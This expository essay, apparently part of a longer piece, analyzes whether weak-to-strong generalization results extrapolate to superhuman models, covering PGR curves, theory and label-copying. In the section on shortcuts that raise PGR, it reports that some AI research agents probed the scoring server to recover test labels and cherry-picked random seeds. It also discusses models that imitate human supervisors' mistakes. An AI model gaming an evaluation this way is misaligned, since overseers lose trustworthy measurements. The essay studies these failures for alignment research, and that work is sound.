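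When humans supervise, the gap starts to grow once models match people at the work in question, because people do not gain effective compute. The gap would be small if a model able to automate alignment research arrived at about that time, but if the model arrived five years later, the gap would exceed four orders of magnitude at every rate in the table that includes some gain in efficiency. The assumption is therefore as much about the order in which capabilities arrive as about the width of the gap.

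The plan relies on a model that can automate machine learning research, and such a model could also shorten these times by speeding up the growth of effective compute. Ho is sceptical that automated research would bring five orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year, but he gives it about a 15% chance. At that pace, software progress alone would cover four orders of magnitude in under ten months.

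### Moving a method to a larger model

The plan depends on training methods that researchers can develop on available models and then use on stronger ones. Wen and colleagues' study is the most direct recent test of this, although they designed most of it for speed. They chose the Qwen pair because the two models differed substantially in ability, the small one did better than chance, and each finetuning run took less than two hours.

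The human researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 using four methods: training on all the weak labels, training only on the confident ones, drawing answers from the student without labels, and training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor. The Claude agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. They could submit unlimited attempts to a server that returned the PGR.

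Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' methods on mathematics and coding, where they could retune the settings but not change the methods. They attribute the second-best method's failure on coding to its heavy use of the student's pre-finetuning answers, which were much worse on code. They used the same pair of models throughout, so these results concern transfer between subjects rather than between scales.

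The larger-scale trial used Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's production training infrastructure, and a dataset of preferences about how helpful chat responses are. The study identifies the method tested as one that had scored 0.78 on the Qwen pair. This was not the agents' most effective method, although Anthropic's announcement describes it that way and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* calls it the winning method. The trial's best configuration improved the result on held-out data by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

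The method treats each weak label as evidence that may be wrong. It works in four steps:

1. Show the untrained student each pair of responses under several prompts and in both orders, and record how strongly it prefers one to the other.
2. Estimate how likely the supervisor is to be wrong on each example, using its confidence and whether the student agrees.
3. Combine the student's preference with the weak label by Bayes' rule to get a corrected label.
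4. Train the student on the corrected labels, then use its new predictions to correct them again.

A simple case shows how this can fail. Suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time and prefers response A, while the student gives B a probability of 90%. The corrected probability of A is

0.7 × 0.1 / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.21

so the label changes to B. If the student gives B only 55%, the same calculation yields about 0.66 for A, and the supervisor's label stands. A student with weak preferences corrects very little.

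Wen and colleagues report that the preferences of Sonnet 4's base model on the production data were too weak to drive meaningful corrections. They suspect that they failed to elicit the model's knowledge, rather than that they hit a fundamental limit. They asked it to choose between A and B in a single token, and did not try having it reason first or scoring the likelihood of whole responses. Their explanation is plausible, but they have not tested it.

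The result is hard to place on any PGR curve because the study gives no PGR for the trial and does not name a weak supervisor. Half a point would be a PGR of 0.05 if the gap were ten points, but 0.25 if it were two. The model, data and infrastructure all changed at once, so the trial does not show that scale caused the failure. The failure is also not evidence that weak-to-strong training in general stops working on production models, since this was one early trial of one method.

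The trial does undermine the inference that a method with a high PGR on a small pair will be useful on a large model. A method that recovered more than three-quarters of the gap in one setting had no measurable effect in another, and its PGR did not predict this. One might even have expected it to do better with Sonnet 4, since it relies on the student's own judgement. Researchers who select methods on small pairs may also discard the ones that larger models need. Wen and colleagues found that ideas involving reinforcement learning or learning from examples in the prompt mostly failed on their small models, but they think such ideas might work on more capable ones.

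### Shortcuts that raise PGR

PGR measures how many answers are correct, regardless of how they were reached. One of the agents' shortcuts on mathematics was to pick the most common answer. On coding, where the task was to judge whether a program was correct, some agents grouped the programs by which language model had written them and learned which groups were usually correct. Others ran the programs against tests and used the results. None of these methods elicits the student's knowledge through the weak labels, and some need neither the weak model nor the student.

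Some agents obtained the answers from the scoring server. They changed only one test prediction at a time and checked whether the PGR rose or fell. They did this for the five examples they were least sure of and recovered the correct labels. Others trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

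Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified these entries, so they do not account for the 0.97. But none of the researchers had predicted the tricks. Every dataset had the usual safeguard, a second test set drawn from different or harder material, but on mathematics and coding the methods that exploited patterns in the data did well on that too. Wen and colleagues conclude that researchers should try such methods on entirely new datasets. A more informative experiment on scale would also keep the method and data fixed while increasing the student's size within one open model family, and would report the supervisor, student and ceiling scores at every size.

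## What a diminishing-returns reading claims

Premise 3 of the extrapolation is that the curve of performance gap recovered (PGR) keeps its shape beyond the tested gaps. A pessimist may instead expect diminishing returns, with weak supervision achieving less and less as models outgrow their supervisors. This could mean that the student recovers a smaller share of the gap, gains fewer points over its supervisor, or leaves more of its ability unused. The same results can support one of these claims and contradict another.

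### Share, gain and remainder

The AlexNet experiment by Burns and colleagues separates the three. AlexNet labelled 40,000 photographs from the ImageNet dataset. The students were two DINO models, which had learned to represent images without labels, so they could not have learned the answers in pretraining. The researchers froze both models and trained only a linear probe on top of each. They kept another 10,000 images for testing.

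| | ResNet-50 student | ViT-B/8 student |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's accuracy | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| Student's accuracy | 60.7% | 64.2% |
| Ceiling | 63.7% | 74.9% |
| Gap (ceiling − supervisor) | 7.1 points | 18.3 points |
| Gain (student − supervisor) | 4.1 points | 7.6 points |
| Remainder (ceiling − student) | 3.0 points | 10.7 points |
| PGR (gain / gap) | 0.58 | 0.42 |

With the stronger student, the share fell, the gain nearly doubled, and the remainder more than tripled. The diminishing-returns reading is therefore correct for the share and the remainder but not for the gain.

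The three claims also differ in strength. If the gap widens while PGR stays between 0 and 1, a falling gain implies a falling share, and a falling share implies a growing remainder, but neither converse holds. If G is the gap and r is PGR, the gain is rG and the remainder is (1 − r)G. As G widens, the remainder grows if r falls or holds steady, and it can grow even when r rises. For example, if the gap doubles from 10 to 20 points while PGR improves from 0.5 to 0.6, the remainder grows from 5 points to 8. The gain falls only if r shrinks by a larger factor than G grows. In the AlexNet experiment, PGR would have had to drop below 0.22 for the gain to fall.

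Economists, by contrast, usually use "diminishing returns" to mean a lower return on the last unit. By that measure, an 11.2-point increase in the gap brought a 3.5-point increase in accuracy, or 0.31 points of accuracy per point of gap.

Which claim matters depends on how the supervised model will be used. Someone who needs a classifier for dangerous code would mainly want to know whether the gain falls. With a fixed supervisor, the student's score is the supervisor's score plus the gain, so a falling gain means that a larger model ends up worse than a smaller one after the same supervision. Burns and colleagues suspect this only for some of the largest chess students. The remainder matters more when the supervised model also writes the code, because it measures competence that the model has but the supervision did not bring out. It therefore indicates how much better the model might understand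 its own code than the classifier does.

Two students are too few to establish a trend, and besides strength, these two differ in architecture and training length. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, while ViT-B/8 is a transformer. The researchers also trained the ResNet-50 probe for 20 passes through the data and the ViT-B/8 probe for 5. Longer training gives a student more opportunity to copy its supervisor's mistakes, so the comparison may understate how much PGR falls as the gap grows.

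### Three curves through the same points

Even a clean trend over a few points says little about what happens far away. Take an invented series in which PGR is 0.60, 0.50 and 0.43 at gaps of one, two and three orders of magnitude of compute. At least three simple curves fit it, with x for the gap in orders:

| Curve | Formula | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 5 | x = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
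| Invented data | | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.43 | | |
| Straight line | 0.68 − 0.085x | 0.595 | 0.510 | 0.425 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Power law | 0.60 · x^(−0.3) | 0.600 | 0.487 | 0.432 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Curve with a floor | 0.267 + 0.476 · 0.7^x | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.430 | 0.35 | 0.29 |

All three curves stay within about 0.013 of the data. At eight orders of magnitude, the straight line predicts that the student recovers none of the gap, while the other two predict that it recovers about 30%.

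The curves also give different gains. If the ceiling rises by 5 points with each order of magnitude, the gain on the straight line peaks at 6.8 points when the gap is four orders and falls back to zero at eight. On the other two curves the gain keeps rising, and at eight orders it reaches about 13 points on the power law and 12 on the curve with a floor. The data stop at three orders, where the gain is still growing on every curve.

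One more measurement at five orders, if accurate to a few hundredths, would separate the straight line from the other two. Separating the power law from the curve with a floor is much harder, because they stay within 0.03 of each other up to eight orders. The power law eventually falls to zero, while the other curve never goes below 0.267, but the power law becomes the more pessimistic of the two only at about 14 orders.

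Measurements of PGR are rarely precise enough for this. On 10,000 test images, a student's accuracy has a standard error of about half a point. Even if the supervisor's and ceiling scores were exact, this would give a standard error in PGR of about 0.07 for the ResNet-50 student and 0.03 for the ViT-B/8 student. The error in PGR is largest when the gap between the supervisor's and ceiling scores is narrow, as it is in most experiments.

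### A limit on the student's improvement

A theory that derived the shape of the curve would be a better guide than a curve fitted to data. The most developed theoretical results concern random-feature networks. In these two-layer networks, training changes only the top layer, and the bottom layer keeps its random starting values. The strength of such a network is its width, the number of units in the bottom layer.

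Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, gave the narrow teacher as much correctly labelled data as it could use, so that only its width held it back. A much wider student started from an output of zero on every input and trained only on the teacher's answers. They measured error as the average squared distance from the truth, on a scale where answering zero every time gives an error of 1. If the teacher's error is e, then

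student's error ≥ ¾ · e²

whatever the student's width or features.

The bound has a geometric explanation. Treat each function as a point, with the zero function at the origin and the truth at distance 1. The teacher is the closest point to the truth among the functions it can represent, which puts it at a distance of √(1 − e) from the origin. Training moves the student from the origin towards the teacher, faster along some directions than others but never past the teacher along any of them. The student therefore stays inside a sphere whose diameter is the line from the origin to the teacher. The truth is outside this sphere, and its distance from the nearest point of it is

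½ · (√(1 + 3e) − √(1 − e))

The student's error is at least the square of this distance, which is never less than ¾ · e².

So a fixed teacher does leave a floor under the student's error, however large the student is. How much the floor matters depends on the teacher. Suppose the student is wide enough to learn the truth perfectly from correct labels, so that the ceiling has no error. PGR, measured in squared error, is then at most 1 − ¾ · e:

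| Teacher's error | Lowest possible student error | Highest possible PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0075 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.33 |

In this model, the cap on PGR does not fall as the student grows. If a person's error e on some task is 0.1, the bound allows even a very large student to remove more than nine-tenths of that error. But e depends on the task. As models take on work that people understand less well, e moves towards 1 and the cap falls.

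A bound on the student's improvement does not show that any student reaches it. Oliveira and Paquette (2026) show that a student can reach the quadratic rate in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*. Their student is infinitely wide, and the inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. The target is a single spherical harmonic, a wave-like pattern whose degree measures its complexity. When the inputs have d dimensions, the target has degree two and the teacher has d³ units, the teacher's error shrinks in proportion to 1/d and the student's in proportion to 1/d². The result depends on an approximation that they support with simulations but have not proved for this two-stage training.

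It also depends on stopping training at the right time. The student learns simple patterns before complex ones, and much of the teacher's error lies in patterns more complex than the target. Stopping after the student has learned the target but before it learns those patterns leaves it with little of the error, whereas a student trained indefinitely reproduces the teacher exactly and has a PGR of zero. The right moment depends on the complexity of the target, which a supervisor who lacks the correct answers may not know.

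Targets that mix simple and complex patterns can make the improvement smaller. Oliveira and Paquette give two examples, both with a large degree-two part and a small degree-four part:

- A teacher with d³ units is too narrow to learn the degree-four part. Its error is proportional to 1/d, and so is that of the best possible student, which can improve on it only by a constant factor.
- A teacher with d⁵ units can learn both parts, and its error is proportional to 1/d³. The best student reaches 1/d⁵ instead of the quadratic 1/d⁶, because by the time it has learned the small part it is already copying the teacher's errors on the large one.

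The narrow-teacher example is the more worrying for human supervision. The teacher's average error is low because the part it misses is small, but a larger student cannot make up for that part. If that part were a rare kind of security flaw that people do not recognize, the student would not learn it from their labels.

Limits other than early stopping can also keep a student from copying its teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* uses the same random-feature model but trains the student until it stops changing, and shows that a limited width and a limited number of weak labels are enough for the student to beat its teacher. In this family of models, then, the student needs some limit on its training time, labels or size. If developers increased all three at once, the student's gain over its teacher could fall.

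The quadratic bound applies to squared error and does not carry over to accuracy, so it cannot be applied to the accuracy curves from the language experiments. A student whose outputs are all one-hundredth of the correct values has a squared error of 0.98, but if only the sign counts, as in a yes-or-no question, it is right every time. *Provable weak-to-strong generalization via benign overfitting* proves that, in a simplified model, a student can still learn to classify successfully when the teacher's labels are nearly random guesses.

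### Noise, blind spots and scaling exponents

Theorists have also asked whether weak supervision changes scaling laws. A law for how error falls with more data often has the form

error = c · n^(−a)

where n is the number of training examples, c a constant and a the exponent. The exponent matters far more than the constant over long distances. Suppose that a teacher's error is n^(−0.25), which is 0.1 at ten thousand examples and 0.01 at a hundred million. A student that always halves this error has the same exponent, and against a perfect ceiling its PGR stays at 0.5. A student with an error of n^(−0.5) has a PGR of 0.9 at ten thousand examples and 0.99 at a hundred million. An improved exponent would therefore be strong evidence against a falling share.

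The published results seem to conflict. *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation* (Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues, 2024) concludes that weak supervision cannot improve the scaling exponent. The paper studies linear regression with more features than examples and no penalty on large weights, so the student fits every label exactly. In this setting, the best possible teacher overweights the directions in which the data vary most and underweights the rest. Even a teacher that only ignores the directions in which the data vary little can produce a student that beats the same student trained on the same number of correct labels, which would put PGR above 1. But when the variation in the data follows a power law, this advantage changes only the constant in the scaling law. Calculating the best teacher's weights also requires the true weights, so the result proves that such teachers exist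 but does not show how to find one in practice.

*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (March 2026) finds that the student's scaling exponent can be better than its teacher's when both models are random-feature networks trained with a penalty on large weights. The student can achieve the best rate that any method can guarantee for the problem, even when the teacher's error does not fall with more data.

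Much of the conflict comes from the baselines. Ildiz and colleagues compare the student with the same model trained on correct labels, which is the ceiling. The 2026 paper compares the student with its teacher. A student can easily improve on a poor teacher's exponent without improving on the ceiling's. The penalty also matters, because it lets the student avoid fitting some of the noise in the labels. The 2026 paper attributes its more positive result to this penalty together with the number of features.

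The quadratic bound assumes that the teacher makes errors only because it is too narrow. A teacher's error can also stay constant because it keeps fitting random noise in its training labels. A student with a suitable penalty can smooth that noise away and approach the truth without breaking the bound. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, find a similar effect in linear regression when both models learn from one example at a time. Their student filters out noise that the teacher picked up during training. They list a mismatch between the two models' features as a separate source of error.

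How well a strong student can learn from human supervision therefore depends on what kind of mistakes people make. Raters get tired, misread and disagree with one another, and these theories suggest that a strong student can overcome much of that. They give far less reason to expect it to overcome a blind spot that all the raters share. The proportion of human error that comes from blind spots probably rises as the work gets further beyond the raters, although none of these papers measures it. If so, a curve from tasks where supervisors' errors are mostly random would be too optimistic for tasks where their errors come mostly from not understanding the work.

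In any case, the scaling exponents cannot provide the curve that premise 3 needs, because they describe the effect of more data, while the extrapolation concerns a larger student with the same human supervisors.

### The gain as disagreement

One theorem does link the gain to something that researchers can measure without the correct answers. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, compare the student's predictions with its teacher's and call the average squared difference the misfit. They prove that

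student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

so the student improves on its teacher by at least as much as it disagrees with it. If the teacher's error is 0.10 and the misfit 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06.

The theorem has four conditions:

- Error is the average squared difference.
- The functions the student can learn form a convex set, which means that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. This is true if training changes only a final linear layer.
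- The truth is one of those functions.
- The student finds the function in the set that is closest to the teacher's labels over all possible inputs.

Under these conditions, the student is the teacher's projection onto the set, like the foot of a perpendicular dropped from a point to a plane. The truth also lies in the plane, so the teacher, the student and the truth form a right-angled triangle, and Pythagoras' theorem gives the result. For an unrestricted linear layer, the gain equals the misfit. For other convex sets, the angle at the student can be wider than a right angle, which makes the gain larger than the misfit.

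Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for a student that can only approximate the truth and sees a limited number of examples. It adds error terms of order √ε, where ε is the smallest error the student could have, and of order n^(−1/4), where n is the number of weak labels. These terms shrink slowly. Halving the term in n takes 16 times as many labels, and an ε of only 0.01 gives a √ε of 0.1, as large as the teacher's error in the example above. In their experiments on synthetic and real data, however, the gain closely matched the misfit.

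Disagreement is easy to measure, but under the theorem it is a sign of improvement only if the student can represent the truth and finds the best fit to the labels. Nobody can confirm the first condition on a question without a known answer, so the theorem does not solve the problem of supervising work that nobody can check.

The same geometry shows how a growing student could go from rising to falling gains. Suppose that each larger student has all the features of the smaller ones and some more. It can represent the truth better, so its ceiling improves. But it can also represent more of the teacher's mistakes, so it copies more of them. For a linear student, the total error is simply the sum of the two parts. Here is an invented case with a teacher's error of 0.10:

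| Student | Error with correct labels | Error copied from the teacher | Total error | Gain | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| Medium | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| Large | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The gain rises from the small student to the medium one, and PGR barely changes. A researcher with only those two results would have little reason to expect the collapse at the large student. The remainder grows throughout because, in this model, it is exactly the error that the student copies.

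There is evidence that language models do not grow in this simple way. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with their supervisors on all three kinds of task. But in chess with the weakest supervisors, accuracy hardly changed as students grew, even though agreement fell. A student that rejects a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question must be right, whereas a chess student can replace one bad move with another. Disagreement with the supervisor is therefore a less reliable sign of improvement on tasks with many possible answers, such as writing code.

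### What the models leave out

The most important omission is pretraining. A random-feature student starts from zero, while a language model starts with much of the knowledge that the weak labels are supposed to bring out. Medvedev and colleagues point out that their bound does not cover students finetuned from a pretrained model. For such a student, the sphere would stretch from the pretrained model to the teacher, and the truth could lie inside it if pretraining had already brought the model close to the truth. The quadratic floor is therefore a poor reason for pessimism about subjects that pretraining covers well. For knowledge that pretraining did not supply, the student is closer to the case that the bound covers.

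Most of these models also keep the student's features fixed. Wu and colleagues defend this by citing theory that very wide networks behave like linear models during training, and later work finding that finetuning language models is approximately linear in the same sense. Burns and colleagues' results give it some support, since students with frozen features and a new linear layer showed much the same patterns as fully finetuned ones. But full finetuning gave better results, and finetuning on weak labels made the correct answers easier to read from a model's activations, so the features do change. A theory with fixed features may therefore predict the direction of a trend correctly but not its size.

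Strength is also simpler in the theory than in language models. In a random-feature network, the stronger model is the wider one, and teacher and student are otherwise alike. Language models also differ in data, architecture and later training. Even in their own experiments, Charikar and colleagues found that the more expressive model was not always stronger. When there was little data to learn from, a less expressive model produced better representations. The theoretical results also concern the accuracy of numerical predictions on inputs like those in training. None of them covers a model that writes long answers, or one that trains against a reward model and finds its weaknesses.

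Finally, these students have no prior information about their teacher. How much of the teacher's error a random-feature network can represent depends on which random features it happens to have. A large language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including human mistakes, and may be able to predict what a person would say about almost anything. It could then represent nearly all of a human supervisor's error, and in the linear model the student copies whatever part of the error it can represent.

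## Why a much stronger student might copy its supervisor

Premise 4 of the extrapolation is that the mechanism behind weak-to-strong generalization still works when the student exceeds every available supervisor. That mechanism depends on imperfect learning, because the student outperforms its supervisor only if it reproduces the supervisor's wrong answers less faithfully than the right ones. If very capable models are better at predicting their supervisors, they could copy the wrong answers just as faithfully, in which case PGR curves from today's models would overstate what human labels can achieve.

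### How often students repeat mistakes

Burns and colleagues measured agreement, the share of test questions on which student and supervisor give the same answer. On two-way questions, agreement and accuracy are closely related. Let a be the supervisor's accuracy, p the share of its correct answers that the student repeats, and q the share of its mistakes that the student repeats. Then

agreement = ap + (1 − a)q

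student's accuracy = ap + (1 − a)(1 − q)

On yes-or-no questions, a student's accuracy and its agreement with the supervisor differ only in how they count the supervisor's mistakes. Repeating a mistake counts towards agreement, while rejecting one counts towards accuracy, because the other answer must be right. Agreement is therefore higher than accuracy exactly when the student repeats more than half of the mistakes. Suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student repeats 95% of its correct answers. If the student repeats 60% of the mistakes, its accuracy is 78.5% and agreement is 84.5%. If it repeats 40% of them, its accuracy is 84.5% and agreement is 78.5%.

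With naive finetuning, the student's agreement with its supervisor was high for all tasks and model sizes, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. A student that answered everything correctly would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor is right, so any agreement above that level must come from the student repeating the supervisor's mistakes.

However, larger students repeated fewer of the mistakes than smaller ones. This surprised Burns and colleagues, since larger models have more capacity to fit the weak labels and the students in this comparison did not stop training early. They suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited finetuning data. Earlier research on distillation had also found that models have difficulty matching another model's predictions even when they have enough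 capacity. This trend is the best evidence for extrapolating, because if it continued, a superhuman student would repeat even fewer of its supervisor's mistakes than GPT-4 did.

The trend has another possible explanation. A student can give the same wrong answer as its supervisor without learning it from the labels, because both models find the question hard. Larger students have fewer of these shared weaknesses, so q would fall with student size even if the tendency to copy stayed the same. A better measure of copying would subtract the share of the supervisor's mistakes that the ceiling model also makes, since the ceiling model never saw the weak labels.

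Shared weaknesses could become more of a problem when the supervisor is a strong AI model. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. A strong supervisor's wrong labels may therefore reinforce errors that the student already tends to make.

### Overfitting to weak labels

Copying can also increase during a single training run. A student can overfit to weak labels before it sees any example twice, by learning the kinds of mistakes its supervisor makes. In the usual kind of overfitting, a model instead memorizes its training examples, often after seeing them several times.

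Burns and colleagues observed this in reward modelling, where students made one pass through the data. Accuracy against the true labels typically rose throughout training when the compute gap between supervisor and student was small, but when the gap was large, accuracy often rose at first and then began to fall well before the end of the pass.

Using the correct answers to choose the best moment to stop training raised PGR by about 0.05 on reward modelling and 0.15 on the language tasks, compared with training to the end. The 0.05 gain is substantial for reward modelling, where students usually had a PGR of only about 0.1. Both gains may be slightly overestimated, because choosing the best of several noisy measurements favours lucky ones. When the correct answers aren't available, training can instead be stopped when agreement with held-out weak labels peaks, but this achieved only about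 a third of the improvement on the language tasks.

These results are compatible with the agreement trend, which compares students of different sizes, whereas overfitting happens to a single student during training. The reason overfitting was worse at wide gaps is less clear. In these experiments, the widest gaps also involved the weakest supervisors, whose labels contain more mistakes for the student to learn. If those mistakes made overfitting worse, a larger student with the same human supervisors might not overfit more on the same questions. It could still overfit more if people had to judge harder work, where they make more mistakes.

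### Which mistakes a student can learn

Burns and colleagues also built artificial supervisors whose mistakes were easier or harder to predict. They extracted the internal features that a mid-sized model computes for SciQ, a set of science questions, and trained linear classifiers on them. Each weak supervisor used only some of the features, while the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra features. The supervisors trained on 10,000 correct answers and then labelled another 13,000 questions.

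| Weak labels | Result |
|---|---|
| The supervisor's own answers | Little improvement over the supervisor |
| Correct answers, with enough flipped at random to match the supervisor's accuracy | Student much more accurate than its labels |
| Answers of a supervisor with 300 features, some flipped at random | Student about as accurate as that supervisor without the flips |

Random errors in the labels do little harm because no student can predict them. With unlimited data, the student that best fits the labels gives each possible answer its probability of being the label. If 30% of the labels are wrong at random, the student gives the correct answer a probability of 70% on every question, so the answer it rates most likely is always right. But if the supervisor always gets a certain kind of question wrong, the student that best fits the labels gets those questions wrong too.

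The mixed case is probably the most like human supervision, because people make both careless slips and shared mistakes. PGR can be misleading in this case. Suppose that raters' underlying judgement is right 80% of the time, and that slips then flip 20% of their answers at random. The labels are right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. A student that filters out the slips and copies everything else scores 80%. If the ceiling is 95%, its PGR is 12/27, or about 0.44, even though it has corrected none of the mistakes in the raters' underlying judgement.

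Comparing several raters would not reveal such mistakes. Li and Cai show that disagreements between supervisors contain information about how their errors differ, but not about the error they all share.

On the language datasets themselves, Burns and colleagues compared the weak model's labels with five artificial sets that had the same error rate. They started from the correct labels and flipped

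- random examples
- the longest examples
- the shortest examples
- the examples on which the ceiling model was least confident
- the examples on which the ceiling model was most confidently correct.

PGR and the course of training both varied widely between these sets. When the errors came from a weak model, students often improved for a while and then started learning the errors. When the labels of the longest examples were flipped, students overfitted much faster, because length is an easy pattern to learn. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

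Human mistakes may often follow patterns that are easy to learn. A reviewer who approves any program too long to read makes an error much like the flipped labels on long examples, as does a rater who prefers longer or more confident answers. Such habits could account for many of the wrong labels on code that nobody can fully check.

### Putting the weak label in the prompt

The most extreme experiment made copying trivial. Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every prompt in which the writer says that they think the answer is correct or incorrect, according to the weak label, and asks what the model thinks. The student no longer had to predict what its supervisor would say, because it could read the verdict. Average PGR fell to almost nothing:

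| Training method | PGR on the original tasks | PGR with the label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Naive finetuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| Confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

The added sentence eliminated the gain just by making copying easier than answering the question. The student still had all its knowledge from pretraining.

The confidence loss, which adds weight to the student's own predictions, still helped on several tasks, but its average improvement was small compared with the spread. The improvement may be small because the added weight, α, starts at zero, so the student first learns from the weak labels alone. If it learns to copy them during this period, its predictions match the weak labels, and raising α only makes it more confident in the supervisor's answers. The method can correct mistakes only if the student still disagrees with some labels when α rises.

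This setting is more extreme than human supervision is likely to be. A model that learns from human ratings would still have to predict how a person would judge each new case. The original experiments are too extreme in the opposite direction, because the students were not specifically trained to predict their supervisors.

### Models that can predict people

Future language models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. A superhuman model may therefore already represent human judgements clearly, including mistaken ones, and training on human labels could lead it to report those judgements instead of answers based on its own knowledge. Burns and colleagues call this problem imitation saliency. The student models in their experiments had never specifically learned to predict smaller models, so the experiments may make this failure look easier to avoid than it will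 be.

Paul Christiano and colleagues described the same danger in 2022, in theoretical work on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even under worst-case assumptions. They use the term "human simulator" for a model that answers as a person would. A human simulator gives the same answers as an honest model on questions that people judge correctly, but it fits the labels better than the honest model does on questions that people get wrong.

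Training could strongly favour copying the supervisor. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of the human raters' labels are correct. A student that always identifies the true answer does best by giving it a probability of 0.9. Its average cross-entropy, the penalty that training reduces, is then 0.33. A student that predicts the raters' labels correctly 97% of the time, with matching confidence, has an average penalty of 0.13, so training favours it. If it could predict only 85% of the labels, its penalty would be 0.42, and training would favour the student that identifies the true answer.

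By this measure, simulating the human beats answering truthfully only when the student can predict the labels more accurately than the truth does. The student can always do this if the prompt contains the label, but never if the supervisor's mistakes are random. The original experiments seem to fall between these cases, since the students learned some but not all of their supervisors' mistakes. A more capable model might predict people well enough to cross the threshold, which could reverse the downward trend in copying. It would be hard to foresee this from smaller models that had not reached the threshold. A lower penalty does not guarantee that the student will become a simulator, though, because that also depends on how easily training finds each strategy.

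Burns and colleagues propose having children supervise today's strongest models, which would test some of this directly. The supervisors would be human, and the models' training data probably includes a good deal about how children reason.

### Answers already in the training text

Burns and colleagues give a second reason why their results may be too optimistic, which they call pretraining leakage. The pretraining text probably contained many of the test questions in some form, for example in online forums. They consider it highly likely that simple science questions like those in SciQ appeared at least implicitly. Because that text included examples of people doing these tasks well, the weak labels may only have had to indicate which familiar task to perform. A model might acquire superhuman knowledge in other ways, such as reinforcement learning, without ever reading it in a correct answer.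 That knowledge may be harder to elicit with weak labels.

Leakage may also have inflated the better results on reward modelling, where students first trained on the text of the candidate responses. People or stronger models may have written some of those responses, so this step may have shown the students examples of stronger work.

Imitation saliency and leakage are related because human text contains both correct answers and human mistakes. The answer keys for language and reward modelling rest largely on human judgement, so a student that answered like a well-informed person could score close to the ceiling and far above its supervisor, giving it a high PGR. If people were the supervisors, the same behaviour would count as copying. A student could therefore achieve a high PGR on these tasks either by telling the truth or by simulating people.

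The AlexNet experiment avoids leakage, and its students still recovered about half the gap, so leakage is not necessary for weak-to-strong generalization. But the experiment cannot show how much leakage contributes on the language tasks. Burns and colleagues suspect, but had not tested, that leakage helps prompting more than finetuning, because a prompt works best when it resembles text the model has already seen. If so, the finetuning results are a somewhat better basis for extrapolation.

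### The effect of more labels

If a student can represent its supervisor's answers, naive finetuning on unlimited weak labels would teach it to match them everywhere, and its PGR would be zero. Naive finetuning can therefore produce a positive PGR only if the number of labels or something else limits what the student learns.

Students saw each example in the reward-modelling data only once, so training longer also meant seeing more new labels. When the gap between student and supervisor was wide, accuracy started falling during that single pass, which suggests that some students received more labels than were useful. This evidence is indirect, because stopping partway through a long run is not identical to training on a smaller dataset.

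*Distillation Scaling Laws* follows this process much further. Its models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and learned from a teacher's next-token probabilities on 8 billion to 512 billion tokens of ordinary English text. A student larger than its teacher could outperform it for a time, but with enough text the student's loss (its error in predicting the next token) rose again and eventually matched the teacher's.

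The scaling law fitted to these runs has the form

student's loss = teacher's loss + a positive term

where the positive term shrinks as the student's size and training data grow. In the limit the student becomes a copy of its teacher. The formula also cannot describe the period when the student is ahead, because it always gives the student a higher loss than the teacher. A law can fit hundreds of runs closely and still miss the effect that matters for weak-to-strong generalization.

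In the same paper, a given student matched weaker teachers' predictions more closely than stronger teachers'. This is discouraging for wide gaps between supervisor and student, because it suggests that a very weak supervisor might be easier to copy, at least with this kind of training. But these students started from random weights, so they had no pretrained knowledge for the labels to elicit. A finetuned language model has such knowledge and might stay ahead of its supervisor for longer.

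*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites *Distillation Scaling Laws* as showing that the student loses its lead over its supervisor even when the capacity gap is large, but the latter paper's discussion of weak-to-strong generalization does not make that claim. In that paper, "capacity gap" means the opposite situation, in which a teacher becomes so strong that its student learns less from it.

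The 2026 paper explains mathematically why an intermediate number of labels can be best. In the simplest version, teacher and student are linear models with the same number of adjustable weights, p, and both are trained to fit their data exactly. With at least p labels, every weight is determined and the student becomes an exact copy of the teacher. With fewer, it learns only the part of the teacher that those examples reveal, usually along the directions where the inputs vary most. If the signal is concentrated in those directions and the teacher's errors lie elsewhere, the student loses more of the teacher's error than of its signal. With too few labels, it loses too much of the signal. In one simulation with 400 weights, the student overtook its teacher at about 17 labels, and its advantage disappeared as the number of labels approached 400.

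A student with greater capacity can behave differently. The paper's second model gives student and teacher random features of a 400-dimensional input, and only 20 of those dimensions carry the signal. With a teacher of 16 features, the paper's formulas give these ranges for two students:

| Student's features | Labels with which it beats its teacher | With very many labels |
|---|---|---|
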